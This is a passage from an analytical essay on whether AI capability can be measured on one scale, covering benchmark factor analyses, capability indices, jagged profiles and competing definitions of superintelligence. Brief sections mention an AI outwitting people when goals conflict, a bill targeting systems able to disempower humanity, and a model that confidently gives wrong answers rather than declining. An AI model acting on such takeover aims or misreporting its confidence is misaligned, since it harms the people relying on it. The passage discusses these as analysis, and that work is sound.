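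The studies disagree about how many smaller factors accompany the large one. Zhu cites one analysis of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight, and attributes part of the disagreement to the rules analysts use to decide how many factors to count. The *ADELE technical blog* gives another reason: factor analysis can reveal the structure of intelligence only if the tests cover most aspects of it, and psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people.

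Pooling models released in different years also makes the general factor look stronger than it is. Suppose one model from 2023 scores 20 on benchmark A and 30 on benchmark B, while another scores 30 on A and 20 on B. Two models from 2026 score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. Within each year, the model that is better on one benchmark is worse on the other. Across all four models, however, the two benchmarks correlate at about 0.95, because the later models are better at both.

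Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date cut the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined an older group of models, whose developers had published their sizes. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks for those models from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the common factor is therefore general progress, but much of it remains among models of similar age or size.

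### The rise and fall of G

Krakauer asks whether this general factor, which he writes as G, has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, one component captured 90% of the variance, or 77% after he removed the trend over time.

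Krakauer then divided the models by period and used four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that. He attributes the decline to specialisation. In the first period, every laboratory was training larger versions of much the same design. Developers later added long chains of reasoning, outside tools and extra training in programming.

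The evidence for a decline in correlations is weak, since the three periods contain eight, seven and four models. Krakauer says that the last group is too small for a statistical test. Correlations can also fall without specialisation, because when most models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to chance.

Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other once G is removed. He subtracted G, the first component, from the scores on the five core benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative and that the average of all ten was −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. G gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero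 on another. If the remainders are about equally large, their average correlation will be near −0.25 whatever the models are like. The average is therefore no evidence that a gain in one ability causes a loss in another. When Krakauer removed the trend over time instead of G, all ten correlations were still positive.

The individual pairs are more informative than the average. With G removed, competition mathematics still correlated with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Krakauer found both correlations in each of the two periods he could test, although the one between competition mathematics and science was much weaker in the second.

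### What a shared factor can show

A shared factor is useful for prediction. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of paid professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance. Three factors explained 81%, a small but consistent improvement with the best-fitting statistical methods. One number therefore contains most, but not all, of the information needed to predict a model's score on a similar benchmark.

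The factor does not explain why the scores correlate. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

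In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half of the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. These models were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, in line with Anthropic's known priorities. This suggests that more than one ability is involved, because a company's priorities should not produce such a pattern if a single ability determined all the results. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude models still did better at software engineering than their overall level would predict, but the two latest had almost closed the gap in mathematics. Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly, or a general improvement may have extended to it, so the change doesn't settle whether there is a single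 underlying ability.

Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, because it uses only differences between models' scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. If every model scored zero, this ability would have no effect on the general factor, however much it matters to people. These studies include no human test-takers, so they support a ranking of AI models but don't show where a person would rank among them.

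### Capability indices

An index goes further than a factor analysis and gives each model a published score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, although most of the models had taken only a few of the benchmarks. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

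score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%.

Researchers can use the formula to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on one benchmark and model B scores 73%, so B is one unit ahead. On a second benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 73%. C is then two units ahead of A and should score about 88% on the first benchmark, which it has never taken. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks that more than 40 models had taken.

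The result is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI likens to an IQ test. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Small differences in score may not reflect real differences in capability. For example, Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 156, with an uncertainty range of 152 to 163, which overlaps GPT-5's range of 147 to 156.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. A highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its field. The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count twice, even though no model's answers had changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which AI models academic researchers test, checked its conclusions on three indices. Two of its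 three hypotheses held on every index, but the third failed on the one published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Scores and rankings on that company's index depend on which tests it includes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced one of its benchmarks with a new version and added another that measures how well models automate office work. On the revised index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led on both new tests, so it would presumably have trailed Claude Fable 5.1 without them. By November, after another revision, GPT-6 Astra had about 57 points.

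The size of the gap between two scores is even less certain than their order. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that such intervals come from modelling assumptions, just as the step from IQ 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. In Ho and colleagues' own figures, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which is linear growth. The same gain corresponds to a roughly 7.6-fold yearly increase in the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, which is exponential growth. Whether machine intelligence is "growing exponentially" therefore depends on the scale chosen, even though both scales put the models in the same order.

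Placing people on such an index would be even harder. Epoch AI notes that its difficulty ratings reflect what is hard for AI models, not for humans. A visual puzzle that most models fail counts as difficult even if most children can solve it, and a quiz on obscure facts may count as easy. Under the formula, anyone who passes a difficult test should also pass easier ones. A typical person would pass the puzzle and fail the quiz, so no value of C would fit both results.

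### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect this kind of mismatch. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but they see no natural way to sort and weight the many possible goals and environments. Someone could devise a formula that gives a system an intelligence of exactly 3.56, but another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different result. They conclude that any single scale is an artificial composite.

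One proposal replaces the linear scale with similarity: an intelligence is *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, which is close to what "human-like" means, and inwardly familiar if it also works by the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. On this view, AI is the *strangest* intelligence people have met, because it has no body to feed, no evolutionary history and a very different internal design. Strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, and even within one field it can combine great insight with mistakes that few people would make.

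Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier give a picture an absurd label. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never understood the picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to image features that people cannot see, and they compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, neither a bizarre failure at one task nor an excellent IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

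The philosopher Susan Schneider describes *savant systems*, which exceed normal human ability in at least one respect and fall below it in others. She puts chatbots such as ChatGPT in this category and contrasts them with "strict AGI", which would be indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. To qualify as strict AGI, a chatbot would have to improve in some abilities and be "dumbed down" in others. Schneider therefore warns against waiting for a machine that behaves just like a person as the sign that superintelligence is near, since such a machine may never come.

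This warning holds even if intelligence lies on a single scale. A system that rises from below human level to above it must at some point equal people overall, but it can do so with a completely different mix of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbers who take different paths to a summit but all pass the three-quarter mark. They also deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, though the warning doesn't depend on this.

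Their case is weaker for comparisons between AI models than for those between models and people. They say a linear scale discards a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. But abilities correlate strongly among current models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, though release dates inflate this figure. A single number therefore loses much less information when used to compare two language models than when used to compare a language model with a person or an octopus.

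Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. Their argument doesn't establish this, because a system that works differently is likely to make different mistakes but won't necessarily score lower. Pocket calculators, for example, work quite differently from people and outperform them at every kind of arithmetic the calculators can do.

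### Jagged profiles in current systems

A capability profile is *jagged* if it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a good candidate for having such a profile. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it first among AI models on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. It ranks second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of hard physics problems and on a broad test of reasoning and knowledge.

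The same model often gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis puts its "hallucination rate" at the highest effort setting at 59%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly. If it answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and declined to answer about 16. Only Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers, but the model is weak at recognising when it can't answer correctly.

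Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar contrast between the model's ability to solve extremely hard problems and its great difficulty working out what its user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, not a measurement. Artificial Analysis compares the model only with other models, not with people, who also guess. The two reports make a jagged profile likely, but people would have to be given the same tasks to confirm where the model is above or below human level.

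Unevenness is easier to prove between two models. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra on the company's overall index, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead at building interactive 3D scenes, by 1,318 points to 1,271, and at controlling robots, by 79 to 75, so neither model is better at everything. A newer model may even be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. On the company's indexes, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than its predecessor but three points lower on programming, mainly because it left more key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

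### Ranking without agreed weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but a weighted average can still be useful, and it misleads only when someone presents it as the one true measure of intelligence. Economists measure inflation with a basket of goods that they could have chosen differently, and the result still helps people negotiate wages. A company that wants an AI system for programming can give programming most of the weight. Epoch AI publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one, so a reader can see that a model with 155 points overall performs like a 160-point model in mathematics.

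Some rankings need no weights at all. The following scores are invented:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Remembering last week's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Model B | 90 | 85 | 0 |
| Model C | 85 | 95 | 0 |
| Person | 60 | 50 | 90 |

Model B dominates model A because it does at least as well on every task and better on two. Every weighted average that gives each task some weight will rank B above A, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree about this pair. Model C and the person also dominate A, but none of B, C and the person dominates either of the others. The result is a partial ranking with A at the bottom.

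Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows, because a single loss is enough to prevent it. Suppose a new model has a 99% chance of beating an old one on any given task, independently of the others. It then has only a 37% chance of beating the old model on all of 100 tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments.

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range, and this can extend the ranking. In the table, model B has a higher average than the person whenever memory counts for less than 25%, and the person has the higher average whenever it counts for more than 28%. How the remaining weight is divided between mathematics and programming affects which average is higher only if memory's weight is between 25% and 28%.

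## What makes an intelligence a superintelligence?

A system that did better than people at every task would rank above them however one weighted the tasks. An early definition of superintelligence, by the statistician I. J. Good, requires this by a wide margin. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. Later definitions relaxed the requirement to surpass people at "all" intellectual activities, and some compared the machine with large groups of people instead of individuals.

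### From Good to Bostrom

Good chose the definition to support an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer and could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Good (1962) had already sketched such a path. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

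Good's argument has a gap because he compares the machine with one person at a time, while people design machines in groups. Bostrom (1998) mentions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that producing a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. A machine could be better than each of them and still achieve less than all 400 together, unless its owners ran many copies of it.

In the same paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. "Practically every" allows exceptions that Good's wording does not. The essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a machine that far surpasses people at everything except fine cooking. This machine would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not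 ultraintelligent by Good's. The exception makes little difference to most rankings. If the machine scored 40 points above the best human at everything else and 60 points below at cooking, people would have the higher average only if cooking counted for more than 40% of the total.

The essay further argues that what matters is whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. A machine might do that without understanding cheesecake or comedy. This is a good test of danger but a poor definition of superintelligence, because the result depends on the contest. Any good chess program outwits everyone at chess, and whether a system could outwit a government depends on what it controls as well as how well it thinks.

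Bostrom left open what a superintelligence might be made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not "intellects", and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

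### Speed, collective and quality

By 2014, Bostrom had broadened his idea of superintelligence to include groups. His book from that year describes three forms of superintelligence, which differ in how they outperform people.

A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a detailed computer simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do more than four years of thinking in four hours, enough to write a PhD thesis. A cup falling one metre, which takes about 0.45 seconds, would seem to take 75 minutes. At a million times human speed, even a signal travelling at the speed of light would seem to take more than 18 hours to reach the other side of the Earth, so very fast minds that worked together would have reason to stay close to one another.

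A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general fields vastly exceeds that of anything existing now. It works by dividing problems into parts that its members can solve in parallel and check separately. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 such scientists alive at once.

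In the book, present organisations still fall short, but because they are not capable enough rather than because they are not intellects, which was the reason in 1998. A 50% increase in the world's population would not change that. It is also doubtful that geniuses' contributions add up as the example assumes. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done.

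A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom suggests that its advantage over people would be at least as great as people's advantage over elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. This advantage would come from some mental ability that no human brain has and that is as useful as the ability to handle complex language.

Bostrom distinguishes between the *indirect reach* and *direct reach* of these forms. Their indirect reach, meaning what they could eventually achieve by any route, is equal, because each could develop the technology to create the others. Their direct reach, meaning what they can do as they are, differs. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order, and a collective does best when a task divides into parts or needs many different skills. Quality has the greatest direct reach, though Bostrom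 says this is true only "in some vague sense". He doubts, for example, that an office building full of lesser writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one novelist wrote.

*Superintelligence 5* argues that extra speed can replace extra people more easily than the reverse. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, 20 of them in steps that must be done in order. A hundred people need at least 20.8 hours, even if coordinating takes no time, while one person working 100 times faster needs one hour. The guide allows one exception, that a group can contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but adds that a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. The argument covers only thinking, and a hundred people can also watch a hundred places at once, which a fast mind with one pair of eyes cannot do.

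Equal indirect reach is a weak kind of equality because, as Bostrom acknowledges, it would also include today's humans if they eventually build a superintelligence. A definition based on it would therefore distinguish little.

### Different in kind, or only better equipped?

Faster thinking and larger numbers of minds are easy to understand as more of the intelligence humans already have. Researchers dispute whether better-quality thinking is something different, and the answer affects what a superintelligence could do that people with better tools could not.

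The evidence for a real difference comes mostly from biology. By Bostrom's figures, a human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so size alone does not explain what people can do. Training does not explain it either, since chimpanzees do not acquire full human language even with intensive human teaching. Culture is a better explanation, but Bostrom points out that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have most of the distinctive human abilities. He also describes people who think normally in other respects but can't recognise a simple tune. If a brain can lack one specialised ability and otherwise work well, there may be useful abilities that every human brain lacks.

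A sceptic can reply that the advantages people usually list for machines are all advantages of equipment. *Superintelligence 5* lists components ten million times faster than neurons, better memory, easy copying and well-coordinated goals. Genewein and colleagues give a similar list, which includes taking in several books in seconds and sharing raw experience among copies. On this view, machines will think as people do, only with more speed and memory, just as a crane lifts as a person does, only with heavier loads. The word "superintelligence" would then wrongly suggest a mysterious difference.

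This objection shows that the lists do not establish a difference in kind, but they were not meant to. Genewein and colleagues chose advantages that grow with computing power, so a better method of reasoning would not appear on such a list, although it could matter more than any advantage that does.

Another objection is that a quality superintelligence differs from a person only in speed. People can in principle carry out any computation by hand, so a person who worked fast enough could reproduce whatever a quality superintelligence did. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, if true, would support the same conclusion.

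In practice, however, speed can't make up for a poor method. Suppose a proof is 1,000 symbols long, in a notation with 50 symbols. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of that length. Someone could in principle find the proof by trying them all, but thinking a million times faster would only reduce the task to the equivalent of 10¹⁶⁹³ strings at normal speed. A mind that recognised promising steps might find the proof in a day. The two differ only in efficiency, so the sceptic is right in principle, but no speed-up that anyone could build would close the gap. Real mathematicians also recognise promising steps. It is an open question how much better than theirs a method could be, but the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that it could be much better.

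Sceptics also ask in what sense an answer is intelligent if nobody could explain it to a person, even with unlimited time. To them, a proof that no mathematician can follow looks more like a failure to communicate than a higher form of thought. If intelligence is success at achieving goals, as Legg and Hutter hold, an explanation is welcome but not required. People can often check a result they can't follow. A computer program can verify each step of a formal proof, and a drug trial can show that a treatment works before anyone knows why.

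### The ladder of thresholds

Definitions also differ in whom a superintelligence has to beat.

| What the system must outperform | Range of tasks | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|
| The best person in one field | One field | Morris and colleagues' superhuman narrow AI |
| The best individuals | All fields, or practically all | Good; Bostrom in 1998 |
| A large organisation of experts | Virtually all fields of human activity | Genewein and colleagues |
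| Humanity combined | General ability | Bostrom's "strong superintelligence" |

The top row differs from the next in breadth. A narrow system may already exceed every other threshold in its own field. For example, no committee of people, however large, is likely to beat the best chess program. The later rows differ in level of ability, and the gaps between them can be very large. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide in the same series, describes how Bostrom orders these levels in time. A machine passes human level, then reaches a "crossover" after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work. It later equals all of human civilisation, and only after that becomes a strong superintelligence.

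As the example of the novel shows, groups do not beat individuals at everything, so the order of the rows needs some care. Genewein and colleagues therefore credit the group with the best result it could hypothetically achieve, whether from its most able member or from a team of the ideal size. A system compared with the group must then beat the best novelist on one task and the best laboratory on another, a standard at least as high on every task as the one for individuals.

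People can use the word "superintelligence" for different thresholds. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), describes superintelligent systems that could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole, which covers the two highest thresholds. But Aguirre's "full AGI" already matches or exceeds top human ability and is highly autonomous, so much of what Bostrom called superintelligence in 1998 would count as AGI for Aguirre.

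### DeepMind's continuum

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed recent account in June 2026. They place three kinds of system on one continuum, using the Legg–Hutter score as a guide. An AGI is roughly as intelligent as a single human. An artificial superintelligence, or ASI, far exceeds that level across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Universal AI, at the upper end of the scale, is AIXI, which real systems can only approach.

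They set no exact scores for AGI and ASI because the scale is a continuum, and they care only that the gap between the two is large. They do not use the score literally, and they expect real systems to be much better at some tasks than others. The first AGI, for example, will already be superhuman at many tasks. A system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would lie between AGI and ASI. They accept that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, because no single person is an expert in everything.

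Genewein and colleagues add a concrete benchmark for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. If there were 20,000 experts, they would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and a system working at ten times their speed would have to do better within a year. The system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, since they count such a collective as one ASI.

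The definition includes a date because people can do more with better tools, textbooks and education. A system that beats the experts of 2010 might lose to the same experts with the software of 2026. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Bostrom's indirect reach allows this, but Genewein and colleagues rule it out by choosing a starting point from which ten years would not be enough to build one. The world's AI researchers had the technology of 2010 and had not built an ASI by 2020, which supports that choice.

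Bostrom's book similarly sets the standard at the abilities of people in 2014. Without a fixed date, whether something counts as a superintelligence depends on which period's people it is compared with. Bostrom notes that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and that people have since gained writing and printing. By the standards of that time, modern humanity could already be close to a collective superintelligence.

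Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that needs no date. A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people, which they call "human obsolescence". This is a higher bar than the first definition. People can ignore a system that doesn't help them, so a well-run combination does at least as well as the people alone, and a system that matches the combination must also match the people. But a system can be far better than the group without making it obsolete, for example if the system scores 95 alone, the group scores 60 alone, and together they score 97.

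They reject this definition partly because people might keep improving the results of AI systems far into the range they want to call ASI. They also find the name misleading, because even when people could add nothing to a system's thinking, someone would still have to direct it towards results that people find useful.

The benchmark they kept is clear but hard to apply, because nobody will hire 20,000 experts for ten years and forbid them to use modern software. Testing AI on unsolved problems is a partial substitute. Genewein and colleagues list several recent cases in which AI solved problems that specialists had failed to solve. These include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups and a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. But few mathematical problems have had tens of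 thousands of experts working on them for a decade, so even a famous solution may fall below the benchmark. A large set of such solutions would also be little evidence of AI's ability in fields outside mathematics.

### What would still limit a superintelligence

No definition on the ladder requires a system to know everything or be able to do anything. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, some of which would matter much sooner than others.

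Some limits on intelligence come from physics. Information cannot travel faster than light, erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second (Bremermann's limit). These limits are far above what present computers and human brains achieve, so on their own they leave room for an enormous increase in intelligence.

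Physical limits on computation matter more when a problem is hard. Suppose a computer as massive as the Earth ran at Bremermann's limit and could test one secret key with each operation. It would try every 256-bit key in about two and a half minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take roughly 10⁷² years. A superintelligence might find a better method than trying every key, but for some problems there may be none. Computer scientists have proved few limits of this kind and assume many others. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any method for solving certain logic puzzles takes exponentially long in the worst case. They also note that good approximate answers are often much easier to find than the worst case suggests.

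No amount of intelligence can overcome the limits of logic. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A superintelligent program couldn't either, although it could settle many individual cases that people can't.

The physical world imposes delays that faster thinking does not remove. In the earlier 100-hour project, suppose 10 of the 20 sequential hours are spent waiting for bacteria to grow. The person who works 100 times faster now needs almost 11 hours instead of one. Simulation can replace an experiment only when it is accurate enough, which is difficult to achieve for living organisms, economies and the weather. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

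Finally, a system can't reason its way to information it doesn't have. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses weather forecasts as an example. Forecasters have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small initial errors grow. If errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once they reach 32 times their original size, the forecast lasts ten days. Extending it to 20 days would require measurements 32 times more accurate, and extending it to 30 days would require 1,024 times the accuracy. The article concludes that beyond a certain point more intelligence brings only limited benefit.

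That conclusion applies better to the weather than to engineering, where people choose materials and designs partly because they behave predictably. A superintelligence could do the same and also build better instruments. Delays and missing data are still likely to matter long before the physical limits on computation do. None of these limits determines whether a particular achievement, such as stopping human ageing, is possible, as Genewein and colleagues explicitly say of their own list.

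### A definition in a bill

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either of two criteria.

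One part of the definition covers AI systems that can, or could easily be modified to, "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range of domains or tasks". The other part covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The part about human performance sets a much lower bar than any general definition on the ladder. The system only has to "match" people, and "a broad range" is less than "virtually all". The summary also does not specify which people count. If a median adult is enough, the definition includes human-level AGI, and anyone who agrees with Chen, Belkin and colleagues that today's systems are already generally intelligent could argue that it includes those too. The part about disempowerment resembles the test of whether an AI can outwit people, but it does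 not mention breadth, so it could apply to a system that was superhuman at persuasion and hacking and poor at everything else.

A wide definition may suit the sponsors' purpose, since a ban that applied only to systems that surpass all of humanity would come too late to be enforced. But it would also put human-level AI under the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, rather than under its pause on other advanced AI development, which would last only until a new federal agency had set rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and people who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years.

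## How do the three categories overlap?

The definition in Sanders's bill covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Other writers treat the two as separate stages, or treat one as a special case of the other. Much of the disagreement comes from how they classify minds. Some use levels, like exam grades, so a system that becomes superintelligent is no longer human-level. Others use kinds, such as cats and dogs, where neither is higher. Others use sets, where one category contains another, as mammals include dogs. A superintelligence may then also be a human-level system.

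### Maps and scales of minds

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who describes a map of possible minds. A tiny circle contains all humans, inside a slightly larger one that contains all biological life. The rest of the map contains every other possible mind. The map lies within a larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection, a process that produces complex organs without having a mind.

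This map shows kinds of intelligence rather than levels, so it has no separate region for superintelligence. A chess program and a machine that could outthink humanity would both lie outside the circle of biological life.

It is also unclear what the small size of the human circle means. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs and proves that there are infinitely many by starting with a mind that has a favourite number and repeatedly replacing that number with the next one, which gives a new mind each time. Doing the same with a simulated person would give infinitely many minds that are like people in every other respect. Counting minds therefore can't show that human-like minds are rare, and the relevant comparison is how differently minds can behave.

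Ivan Havel's "intelligence space", which Yampolskiy also describes, shows both the kind and the level of an intelligence. The space has one axis for every ability, human or not, and each intelligence is a single point whose coordinates are its capability profile. A human-like system lies in roughly the same direction from the origin as people do, and a superhuman one lies further out along every axis that matters to people.

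J. Storrs Hall, author of *Beyond AI* (2007), has a list that mixes levels of intelligence with kinds, although it looks like a single ranking. The definitions below follow Yampolskiy's summary.

| Term | Meaning | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | Less capable than humans | Level |
| Diahuman | Human-level in some areas but not general | Breadth |
| Parahuman | Similar but not identical to humans, such as an augmented person | Kind |
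| Allohuman | As capable as humans, but in different areas | Level and kind |
| Epihuman | Slightly beyond human level | Level |
| Hyperhuman | Much more powerful than humans | Level |

An augmented person who was slightly more capable than everyone else would be both parahuman and epihuman. A chess engine is hyperhuman at chess and hypohuman at everything else, so no single level describes it.

Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by grading performance and breadth separately. They match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI to their Emerging AGI level, Legg's to Competent and OpenAI's to Virtuoso, so "AGI" can refer to several levels below superintelligence. But the two scales are not fully independent. A system that does something no human can do outperforms every human at it, so Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might also have a wider range of skills,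 including communicating with animals.

### When does AGI equal superintelligence?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy ranks human-level AI at or below AGI and equates AGI with superintelligence. This follows largely from his definition of a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. If a superintelligence had an ability that a general agent could never learn, the agent would not be general, so nothing can rank above AGI. People rank below it because machines can learn some things that people can't. Yampolskiy adds that an AGI could achieve whatever Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligences could.

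Yampolskiy's definition does not quite establish that AGI and superintelligence are equal. A system might beat people at every human task and still be unable to learn some task that people can't do either. It would be a superintelligence by most definitions but not an AGI by his. The two are equal only if a superintelligence must also be able to learn everything. Equating them also leaves out speed, since an AGI might need a million years to learn what a superintelligence could learn in an afternoon.

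With weaker definitions of "general", the equation fails:

| What "general" means | How superintelligence is related to AGI |
|---|---|
| Able to learn anything that any agent can learn | It can't exceed AGI |
| Intelligent in every intellectual domain | It is a subset of AGI |
| About as capable as the median human | It is a much higher level |

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the middle definition. It follows Good in requiring a superintelligence to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. Under this definition, every superintelligence is general, but not every general system is a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use the last definition.

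*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* also argues that if AGI is possible, superintelligence almost certainly is too. Anyone who denies this must believe that machines' general intelligence stops at about the human level, which becomes harder to defend as machines overtake people in more domains. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker if a different machine outperforms people in each domain, because the definition of superintelligence requires one machine to do so in all of them.

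Yampolskiy claims that his definitions also settle how quickly superintelligence will follow AGI. If the two are the same, no time passes between them. But his definition makes AGI much harder to reach. If engineers need 20 years to get from human-level AI to a machine that can learn anything, calling that machine AGI doesn't shorten the time.

### Human-like AI and universal AI

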